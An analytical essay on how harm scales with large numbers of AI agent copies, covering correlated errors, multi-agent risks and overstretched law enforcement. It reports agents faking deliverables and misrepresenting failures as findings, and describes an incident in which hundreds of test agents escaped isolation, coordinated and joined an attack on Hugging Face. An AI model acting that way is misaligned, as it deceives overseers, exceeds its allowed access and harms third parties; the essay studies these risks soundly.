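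Others doubt that there is anything to count. Schmidt (2023), in *You've never talked to a language model*, calls it a category error to think a chatbot's user is talking to an entity, because the model just processes and continues a text. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds Chalmers's concepts useful but thinks Chalmers focuses on the mechanics and avoids the harder question of experience.

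The argument from numbers depends only on how much the copies do, so it doesn't require settling this dispute. A tax office, for example, takes the same time to read an objection whoever or whatever wrote it. The dispute would matter if agents had claims of their own. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that minds that could be mass-produced might together have an enormous claim to resources. If agents had such claims, a voting system would need a rule for whether a copied thread counts as one voter or two.

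### Speed

Hours alone understate what a copy can do if it also works faster than a person. In a passage that *Counting AGIs* quotes, Amodei expects a leading model to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* imagines a leading company running about a million copies at 50 times the speed of human thought. These would do as much thinking per hour as 50 million people. (The copies in that scenario are superintelligent, but the arithmetic is the same for human-level ones.)

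Running more copies and running each copy faster use the same hardware, so a chip that runs each copy faster can usually run fewer at once. Multiplying the largest possible number of copies by the highest possible speed therefore counts the same chips twice.

The advantage also depends heavily on the task. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that an agent produces as much code or documentation as 10 to 100 people, but operates ordinary desktop software no faster than one person, and perhaps more slowly. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 72.7 percent of the time and people 72.4 percent. But agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps and had to stop and compute before each one. Newer models are quicker. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a later version of the test, compared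 with about 75 for its predecessor.

The estimate of 10 to 100 people looks high compared with the earlier calculation from METR's tasks, in which a session that never stopped did the work of 0.5 to 4.5 employees. METR timed finished pieces of software work, and an agent that writes very fast can still take a long time to get something right. If an office accepts complaints by email, only writing speed matters, and one session may be equivalent to many people. A slow online form gives an office some protection, at least until deployers start more sessions.

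### Reliability

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports a score of 41.3 percent, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

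It would be natural to conclude that a session of Fable 5.2 is worth 0.413 of a freelancer, but somebody has to find out which results are good. Suppose that a job takes a person $T$ hours, that checking an agent's attempt takes $c$ hours, and that the attempt is acceptable with probability $p$. If the person redoes every failed job from scratch, the average time per job is

$$c + (1-p)\,T,$$

which is less than $T$ only if $p > c/T$. Take a ten-hour job that needs two hours of checking (invented numbers). At Fable 5's success rate the average is 10.4 hours, so the person would do better without the agent. At Fable 5.2's rate it falls to 7.9 hours, and each person gets through about 27 percent more jobs. A million extra copies would not improve on that, because the checkers have no more time to give.

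Copies could check each other, but so far they are poor judges of this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human judges did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. A critic agent did help during the work by sending flawed drafts back for revision.

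Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, as Mantell and Stewart describe, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Every one of the results would still have needed revision or been fit only for rejection. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra joined a further round in November, and again no model met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

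These agents are not yet human-level in the sense that the argument from numbers requires. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with important gaps. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer, and agents fail at some things that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. But scores on the index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about 13 months, which gives little reason to expect the discount for poor work to last.

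Even now, the discount for unreliability applies mainly to useful output. An employer can throw away a bad report, but an official has to read a badly argued appeal before rejecting it, which may take longer than reading a good one. An unreliable agent can therefore count as less than one person in the labour market but more than one person at a public office.

### Work that copies cannot share

A million copies may also achieve much less than a million times what one achieves. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling all the labour and materials in a factory at least doubles its output, because the factory can do the same thing twice. Research is different because two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm.

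Some steps also have to wait for others. Suppose a project takes one agent 100 days, ten of which are spent on steps that must happen in order. Ten copies sharing the other 90 days of work would finish in 19 days, a thousand would finish in slightly over ten, and a million would still need ten. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hired, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

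Trammell proposes that the effective amount of research is the smaller of two quantities: the research effort available, and the amount that existing methods can divide, coordinate and recombine. AI copies have an advantage in coordination because they can start with the same notes and pass each other code and results, but they tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

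Trammell still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI progress would be much faster than today if automated researchers far outnumbered human ones. The disagreement is over how long extra copies keep helping, which Trammell says hardly anyone has studied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing at what size they start to duplicate each other's work.

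For research, then, the effective population could be far smaller than the number of sessions. This limit hardly affects the bookkeeping firm, because one customer's accounts don't have to wait for another's. It protects an office that receives complaints even less, because agents can write complaints without coordinating, and a duplicate that would be worthless as research still takes somebody time to identify.

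## Does harm grow in step with the number of agents, or faster?

Under the formula $H = rN$, doubling the number of agents doubles the harm on average. That average is the same whether the incidents happen one at a time or all at once, and it is correct only if adding agents doesn't change how the existing ones behave. Both points matter for agents that are copies of one model and can send each other messages.

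### A billion independent agents

Let $p$ be the chance that one agent causes a serious incident in a given year, and suppose that it is one in a million. (For chances this small, $p$ is practically the same number as the rate $r$.) Among $N$ agents, the expected number of incidents is $Np$. Each agent gets through the year without an incident with probability $1-p$. If the agents are independent, so that one agent's behaviour gives no clue to another's, all of them get through it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one incident is therefore

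$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

| Agents | Expected incidents a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 percent |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5 percent |
| 1 million | 1 | 63 percent |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995 percent |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically certain |

For shoplifting or small frauds, the expected number matters, and it grows in direct proportion to the number of agents. For a harm so large that even one case is unacceptable, such as the release of a dangerous virus, the last column is more useful. To keep the chance of any incident at 0.1 percent with a billion agents, $p$ would have to fall to one in a trillion.

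Testing could hardly establish a figure that low. If agents run for $n$ agent-years without an incident, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that $p$ is below about $3/n$. Showing that $p$ is below one in a million would take about three million incident-free agent-years, and showing that it is below one in a trillion would take about three trillion.

If incidents are independent, their yearly total is at least predictable. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically differs from its average, is $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$, or about 32 for a billion agents. In 95 years out of 100, the total would be between about 940 and 1,060. Insurers could use that range to set premiums, and police forces could use it to decide how many officers to hire.

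### When copies go wrong together

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the bookkeeping firm's model misreads a new tax rule, all 10,000 sessions probably misread it, and 200 customers file returns with the same error. If 200 human bookkeepers did the work instead, only some of them would misread the rule.

In the most extreme case, all billion agents share a single trigger, so either all of them cause an incident or none do. The trigger might be a date, a news story or a malicious message that they all read. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any year. Each agent's $p$ is then still one in a million, and the expected number of incidents is still 1,000 a year. But almost every year has no incidents, and a year in which the trigger occurs has a billion. Someone who examined only one agent, for however long, would measure the same $p$ whether the agents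 fail together or independently.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these two, and the correlation $\rho$ between agents measures where. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always go wrong together. To find the variance of the total (the square of the standard deviation), start with each agent's own variance, $p(1-p)$, and add it up $N$ times. Then add $\rho\,p(1-p)$ for each agent paired with each of the $N-1$ others. The result is

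$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

In every row of the next table there are a billion agents and an average of 1,000 incidents a year.

| How the incidents arise | Correlation $\rho$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent goes wrong independently | 0 | 32 |
| A trigger with a 10 percent chance each year sets off about 10,000 agents | 0.000009 | 3,000 |
| A trigger with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year sets off about 10 million agents | 0.01 | 100,000 |
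| A trigger with a one-in-a-million chance each year sets off all of them | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The second row is the most worrying in practice. A correlation of nine in a million makes the standard deviation almost a hundred times larger, because the formula multiplies $\rho$ by $N-1$. With only 1,000 agents, the same correlation would raise the variance by less than one percent, so a trial of that size would almost certainly not detect it.

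Correlation by itself does not raise the expected number of incidents, but it can raise the harm, because people and institutions cope better with incidents spread over time than with many at once. Suppose the authorities can deal with 2,000 incidents a year. If the agents are independent, the authorities deal with every incident. If one trigger sets off every agent, they deal with 2,000 incidents out of a billion, and almost 1,000 a year go unhandled, averaged over all the years. The number of agents, the behaviour of each one and the average number of incidents are the same in both cases.

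People also cause harm together, as in riots, panics and bank runs. A fair comparison therefore depends on whether copies of a model are more alike than people are.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The variety of models on the market should offer some protection. To see how much, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Most of their data came from two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's HELM, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions.

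Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. The researchers therefore took pairs of models, kept only the questions that both got wrong, and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. A Helm question has three wrong answers, so models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. The models tested agreed 60 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have more options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

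Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models.

Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who took the same test would also agree more than a third of the time. The study has no human comparison group, but it cites work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

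Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models get a question about Colombian law wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how such similarity affects job applicants. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same model. In the simulation, up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants ($0.75^{20}$) would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from the set, about 20 percent got none.

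Part of that 20 percent is justified, because an applicant who is wrong for the job ought to fail everywhere. The rest is a harm that nobody would find by auditing one firm. A mistake that all the models share can lose an applicant every interview, rather than the one lost to a biased or careless recruiter. However, Peng and Garg, whose theoretical work the study builds on, point out that about as many people get hired under monoculture and that those who get offers tend to get several, so applicants may be better off on average.

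All of these tests measure answers, but an agent's actions also depend on other things, such as its instructions and what it finds as it works. Two copies of one model with different tasks may never encounter the situation that triggers a shared error. Still, if models from rival companies share this many errors, copies of a single model probably share at least as many.

### Harms that take more than one agent

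So far each incident has had one culprit. Some harms arise between agents, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Among $N$ agents there are

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is 499,500 for a thousand agents and about 500 million billion for a billion. Suppose that any given pair has a one-in-a-trillion chance each year of causing harm that neither agent would cause alone (again an invented figure). A million agents would then cause one incident a year individually and half an incident in pairs. A billion agents would cause 1,000 individually and 500,000 in pairs.

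That calculation assumes that every agent can interact with every other, which is rarely true. People in a large city don't deal with millions of others. If each agent deals with 100 others however many there are, the number of active pairs is $50N$, and harm grows in proportion to the number of agents. The real growth is probably somewhere between these two cases. Most agents work on separate tasks for separate deployers, but they read the same websites, trade in the same markets and can write to thousands of strangers in an hour.

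Other harms need a minimum number of participants. A bank can easily pay out a hundred worried customers, but it may fail if a hundred thousand withdraw their savings on the same afternoon. If customers leave such decisions to their agents and the agents all react to the same rumour, the bank may fail even though each agent acted prudently for its own customer.

When a harm requires a minimum number of willing agents, the risk can appear suddenly as the population grows. Suppose a harm takes 100 willing agents and one agent in a million is willing. Ten million agents include about ten willing ones, and the chance of reaching 100 is practically zero. At 100 million agents the chance is about even, and at a billion it is nearly certain that there are enough. The willing agents would also have to find each other, which is hard for human conspirators because they can't be sure whom to trust.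 It may be easier for copies, since each has some idea of how the others will respond.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts such problems into three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal get in each other's way, agents with different goals fight, or agents cooperate against the interests of everyone else. It also lists seven conditions that make failure more likely, including network effects, destabilising feedback and selection pressures. The authors add that most other surveys of AI risk mainly cover single systems.

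One of the survey's case studies is the German petrol market, where many stations began using software to set prices. Economists led by Stephanie Assad found that in places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all the competitors had adopted it. A single station's software did drivers no harm there, so an inspector who tested each station's software separately would have passed all of it.

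### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the afternoon's trading in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

An investment fund wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. It used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They did not want to hold them for long, so they began selling them, largely to each other. In one 14-second stretch, they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only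 about 200 to their combined holdings.

This passing back and forth counted as trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although hardly anyone new was buying. The fall then spread to individual shares, some of which traded at a cent and others at $100,000. In the futures market, the fall ended when the Chicago exchange's safeguard halted trading for five seconds, and prices then steadied and began to rise.

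As far as the regulators could tell, the fund's program did what its owner had told it to do. US prosecutors later charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that had added to the pressure on prices. The crash is good evidence that individually harmless rules can combine to cause harm. But the programs were much simpler than today's agents, and only a small number of firms ran the fastest ones, so the crash is weak evidence about very large numbers of agents.

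### Seven hundred agents join an attack

The closest thing to a direct observation of many capable agents going wrong together is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each meant to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, and described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, over which California has since sued OpenAI.

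These figures are inconsistent with agents acting independently. "Tens of thousands" means OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, so the 700 that took part were at most 3.5 percent of the total. But of the 533 agents active on the shared message board while the attack was accelerating, over 90 percent quickly joined. Whether an agent took part depended largely on whether it had found the others.

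The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of contact between agents. Most of the agents that found the board had a task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, and they were already looking for a way to cheat before they met.

The agents were also very alike. Greenblatt (2026) identifies one unreleased OpenAI model as the main one involved and attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

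The agents were also more capable because there were many of them. As a group they reached several goals that the investigators thought a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. One agent sent out about a tenth of all the work assignments, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Their coordination was far from perfect. They duplicated work and had some open conflicts, and the attack faded after its main coordinators' sessions ended.

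These agents were not as safe as people, so the incident is better evidence about $\rho$ than about $p$. Testing one agent at a time, in the isolation that OpenAI intended, could have revealed a willingness to cheat, but not hundreds of agents dividing up the work.

### Safer cars, shared faults

Waymo's driverless cars come much closer to the case the argument from numbers assumes, because each one is safer than a typical human driver. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). At that rate, Waymo's cars could drive more than five times as far as people do before being involved in as many injury crashes.

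In November 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. California still barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet repair (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

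When a Waymo car drives into a closed road, every car with the same software might do it at the next closure, whereas a human driver who does it shows only that one person was careless. It therefore makes sense to stop all the cars. But if a fault ever stopped their service on city streets too, where they give more than half a million rides a week, all the passengers would need another way to travel on the same day.

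The 82 percent figure still holds, so a city that replaced its drivers with Waymo's cars would probably have far fewer injuries in an ordinary year. It is harder to know whether the city would also be safer in its worst year, because 270 million miles are enough to measure common crashes but may not include a rare fault that affects every car.

### One fix for every copy

Shared faults do have an advantage, because a developer can repair them all at once. One software update can correct a million cars, while careless drivers have to learn one by one. This benefit is very large if the fault causes incidents gradually. Suppose a billion agents cause 1,000 incidents a year, spread evenly, or about three a day. A developer who noticed the first few and repaired every copy within a week would cut the year's total to about 20, which is far faster than police forces or schools improve human behaviour.

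But the repair helps only if there is time to make it. If all the copies meet their trigger on the same afternoon, the damage is done before anyone has written the update. How much the repair helps therefore depends on how close together the failures happen, which a test of one agent cannot measure.

Updates also have to reach every copy. The developer of a closed model can replace it on its own machines, but nobody can force an update on people who have downloaded an open model. An update that does reach every copy can introduce a new fault in all of them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

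### Can agents check each other?

Extra agents could also work as inspectors. Suppose each inspector misses one bad action in ten. If three inspectors miss things independently, only one bad action in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same actions, one in ten still gets through.

Language models are worryingly close to the second case. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the grader's own company. On Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but majority voting could not identify which one.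 In the July incident, the agents on the message board were best placed to raise the alarm, but nearly all of them joined the attack.

Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement avoid this problem. The exchange's five-second pause in 2010 required no understanding of what was going wrong. A cap on how much money an agent can move in a day, or on how many messages it can send, works the same way. Such limits would also stop some good transactions, and someone has to choose them before knowing what the failure will look like.

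### Have more agents meant more cyber incidents?

If harm were growing faster than the number of agents, computer crime is one of the first places it should show. The figures so far are mixed. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and again in September. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident.

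This is evidence against a sharp rise in harm, but a poll could easily miss a smaller one. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the capacity to run agents increases by just under half in three months. If AI agents had caused 5 percent of incidents in June (an invented share) and their incidents had grown in step with that capacity, the total number of incidents would have risen by only about 2 percent. The polls also asked individuals, while many attackers target companies.

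*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online register of published reports, lists 80 attacks in 2025 in which the attackers used or probably used AI, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 2.5 times the 2025 total, an increase smaller than the growth in capacity to run agents. The register includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, so the increase may partly reflect greater attention. In most of the listed attacks, AI only assisted a human attacker, but the share in which it did at least part of the work itself rose from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026.

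*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to cyberattacks, insure against them or sell related technology. Most of them reported a sharp increase in breaches in October. Many put the increase at 30 to 100 percent, compared with a year earlier or with the rest of 2026. These companies profit from alarm about hacking, and the October increase may turn out to be a brief spike. But the Epoch AI polls ended in September, so they don't contradict the survey.

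Most of these attacks presumably began with people who wanted to do harm, so they are weak evidence about agents that behave as well as an ordinary person. But they do show what happens when there are more incidents than responders can handle. Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps victims of hacking, had no staff to spare by the end of October. On October 29th it turned away as many victims as in the whole first half of the year. Refusals rose far more than even a doubling of breaches would suggest, because extra cases only added to the staff's work until everyone was busy, and after that every further victim had to look for help elsewhere.

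## Could law enforcement keep up with many more actors?

When the security company Sygnia ran out of staff, hacking victims had to look elsewhere for help. When a police force runs out of staff, people who notice that it can't respond also have less reason to obey the law. The argument from numbers has so far treated the offence rate $r$ as fixed for each actor. But if $r$ depends on how busy the police are, adding more actors can by itself raise it.

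### How punishment deters

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, an economics essay first published in 1968, treats a would-be offender as someone deciding whether to take a gamble. Let $G$ be the gain from an offence, $F$ the penalty in the same units, and $q$ the chance of punishment. In the simplest version of the theory, the threat of punishment deters the offence when

$$qF > G.$$

A government can deter people by catching more offenders or by punishing them more severely. If the penalty is ten times the gain, any chance of punishment above 10 percent is enough to deter them.

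But it can't choose $q$ freely. With $H$ offences a year and an enforcement capacity of $K$,

$$q \le \frac{K}{H}.$$

With $K$ fixed, every extra offence makes all the others a little safer to commit. *Traders, Cops and Robbers* (Anderson and Bandiera, 2003) describes a similar effect, "safety in numbers", in a model of illegal trade where each shipment is more likely to get through when there are more shipments.

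Mark Kleiman, who studied crime and drug policy, made this feedback central to his book *When Brute Force Fails*. His shorter piece *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) explains it with a classroom. When a boy in a well-behaved class throws a spitball, the teacher can give him her full attention, and the other children learn from what happens to him. In an unruly class, she is busy breaking up a fight, so he gets away with it and the others learn that they can too. Kleiman argues that the same teacher and children could end up in either situation, depending on a few accidents at the start of the lesson.

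### From one million actors to ten million

Suppose the authorities can handle 1,000 cases a year and the penalty is ten times the gain. Half a percent of actors commit one offense a year regardless of the risk. The rest offend only if they expect a net gain.

| Actors | Offences by the 0.5 percent | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty | Does offending pay for the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
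| 1 million | 5,000 | 20 percent | 2 times the gain | No |
| 2 million | 10,000 | 10 percent | Equal to the gain | Break-even |
| 10 million | 50,000 | 2 percent | 0.2 times the gain | Yes |

With one million actors, the threat of punishment deters those who aren't already offending, but with ten million it no longer does, so they start offending too. If all ten million offend once a year, the chance of punishment for each offence drops to 0.01 percent.

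The actors in the first and last rows have the same character, since in both populations half a percent offend regardless and the rest respond to the odds of punishment. A test that compared them one at a time would find no difference. This is a problem for the per-agent comparison because the human record it uses as a standard comes from societies where the police can usually cope. That record shows how people behave when they face a reasonable chance of punishment.

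As the number of actors grows, order becomes fragile well before it becomes impossible. With one million actors, order lasts only while offences stay below the tipping point of 10,000. If offences rose from 5,000 to more than 10,000 for a reason other than growth, and stayed there long enough for people to notice, everyone would gain by offending and the disorder would sustain itself. A shared fault that made one agent in 200 break the law would be enough. With 1.8 million actors, the stubborn offenders already commit 9,000 offences, so an increase a fifth as large would have the same effect.

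Restoring order is much harder than maintaining it. To keep ten million actors in order, the authorities would need to handle just over 5,000 cases a year, five times their present capacity. Once everyone is offending, they would need to handle over a million cases a year to raise the chance of punishment back above 10 percent, unless they could persuade everyone to stop at once. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman, 2016) similarly concludes that enforcement has more effect before an illegal market has grown than afterwards.

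They also find that targeted enforcement works better than spreading the same effort evenly. In the example, the authorities could announce that they will pursue offences in one region first. With 1,000 cases, they could keep order among just under two million actors. The other eight million would face no enforcement, and the authorities could not move on to them later, because the stubborn offenders in the first region would keep using up all the capacity.

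### What would soften the tipping point

The example makes four assumptions that are not quite true. It assumes that enforcement capacity is fixed, that everyone gains the same from an offence, that everyone knows the odds, and that only the fear of punishment stops people from offending.

Most people would not steal even if they were sure of getting away with it. If nine in ten of the deterred actors are like that, the ten million would commit about 1 million offences rather than 10 million, but the chance of punishment would still be only about 0.1 percent. Differences in how much actors stand to gain matter more, because they can make offending spread gradually rather than all at once. The actors with the most to gain start first, each new offender lowers the risk for the next, and the process may stop partway. People are also slow to notice that the odds have changed, which gives the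 authorities time to hire.

If law enforcement agencies hire fast enough, they can keep the chance of punishment from falling and crime from surging. If they can handle 10,000 cases a year for ten million actors, the chance of punishment is again 20 percent. Human populations take decades to grow tenfold, but the capacity to run agents would grow that much in about 18 months at its recent rate of 4.6-fold a year.

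Becker's theory can apply to AI agents through their deployers. An agent doesn't pay fines or go to prison, but its deployer can do both, and can choose the agent's instructions and the model it runs on. A deployer who sees competitors break the law and go unpunished has the same reason as anyone else to copy them.

### The case of robocalls

Robocalls are automatically dialled calls that play a recorded or artificial voice. They are a useful test case for overstretched enforcement because one person with a dialling program can make as many calls as thousands of people dialling by hand. Many robocalls are legal, such as pharmacy reminders, but in the United States most automated sales calls are illegal without the recipient's written consent.

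Americans received 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025, and the yearly total has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, according to YouMail, a call-blocking company, whose figures appear in Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, 49 percent of them telemarketing or suspected scams. A single campaign offering personal loans made more than 40 million calls that month.

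The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can fine illegal callers but can't sue to collect, so it refers unpaid fines to the Justice Department. The department actively pursued two of the nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). It often can't find the offenders or has more urgent cases.

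In 2024, the FCC issued only one final fine under the main robocall laws. It fined Steve Kramer $6 million for sending New Hampshire voters a fake recording of President Biden's voice, made with AI, two days before a primary election. The order came eight months after the calls. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) adds that neither the agency nor the Justice Department collected any money for such violations that year. The Congressional Research Service mentions a $9.9 million penalty that the department "recovered" from an Idaho man in 2024, but this may mean that it won the case rather than that he paid.

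Older figures are no better. The FCC imposed $208 million in fines over about four years and collected $6,790, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Harton (2019) summarises. In Compliance Magazine's *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid* relays a broader count from the same newspaper, which found that $121 million of the $1.5 billion in penalties since 2004 had been collected, or about 8 percent. The other agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), runs the national Do Not Call registry, which lists people who don't want sales calls. Violators have paid nearly $400 million since the registry began in 2003, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

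These numbers allow a rough check of Becker's condition. *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) reports that Americans received 29.6 billion scam calls and texts in 2025 and lost $2 billion to them, or about 7 cents per call or text. The $400 million in fines, spread over 22 years, comes to about $18 million a year, or 0.06 cents per call or text. The gain is therefore about a hundred times the expected fine. This comparison leaves out the cost of calling and the risk of prison, and many of the fines were imposed on telemarketers rather than swindlers, but no plausible correction for these would close a hundredfold gap.

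The simple model partly explains why the number of robocalls hasn't exploded. In its disorderly state, everyone who is willing to offend already does, so the total stops growing. Call blocking and people no longer answering unknown numbers probably explain the rest, by making each call less profitable. Most businesses also have a reputation to protect and don't join in, however low the odds of a fine. The figures begin too late to show robocalls tipping from order into disorder, but they do show that an activity can go almost unpunished for years after lawmakers and regulators have made it a priority.

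### What caller authentication achieved

Scam callers often "spoof" their calls, making a false number appear on the recipient's screen. Since 2021 the FCC has required large phone companies to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to counter this. The company where a call starts adds a digital signature and one of three grades. The top grade means the company knows the caller and has confirmed their right to use the number. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and uses the grade to decide whether to put the call through, label it as likely spam or block it.

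The Congressional Research Service credits the system with a fall of about 11 percent in spoofed and illegal high-volume calls from 2021 to 2022. Complaints to the FCC about deceptive caller ID fell by 49 percent between 2021 and 2024, while those about unwanted sales calls fell by 25 percent. Complaints to the FTC rose in fiscal year 2025 but were still about half their 2021 level, according to Orrick's *FTC releases its 2025 National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). Some people may have stopped complaining, but that would not explain why complaints about caller ID fell so much faster than those about unwanted sales calls.

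Authentication helped less than it could have because so many calls bypass it. Large phone companies have almost finished installing the system, but only about 45 percent of all call traffic gets the top grade, mostly because smaller companies still use old equipment. Callers have also found ways to get the top grade. Kramer's calls had it because his phone company, Lingo Telecom, vouched for a number that belonged to someone else. Others rent real numbers for a short time, as the consumer group NCLC (2026) points out. The system also doesn't cover text messages. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, though much of that growth might have happened anyway.

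Regulators have lately put more effort into policing phone companies. In August 2025 the FCC removed nearly 1,400 small providers from a database, which meant other companies had to refuse their calls. Two months later, robocalls fell to their lowest monthly level in several years. By July 2026 they had risen more than 15 percent, presumably because new or surviving providers took over the traffic. The crackdown may still have had a modest lasting effect, because there were 48.7 billion robocalls in the 12 months to July, about 7 percent fewer than in 2025.

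Spam did not follow the total. It rose from an average of 2.14 billion calls a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion in 2025, a six-year high, according to Keane's (2025) summary of *Ringing in Your Fears 2025* by Murray, Tracy and Mela of the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. The July 2026 figure for telemarketing and suspected scams was 2.13 billion, so if the two counts use the same categories, spam has fallen back to about its 2024 level.

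The people behind illegal robocalls mostly mean to cheat or pester, so robocalls are poor evidence about the conduct of well-behaved agents. They are better evidence about $K$. After more than thirty years of legislation, the authorities still punish very few callers, and most of their recent progress has come from rules for the companies that carry the calls.

### Punish the deployer

Enforcement should be easier when many agents share one well-known deployer, because a single case can then cover them all.

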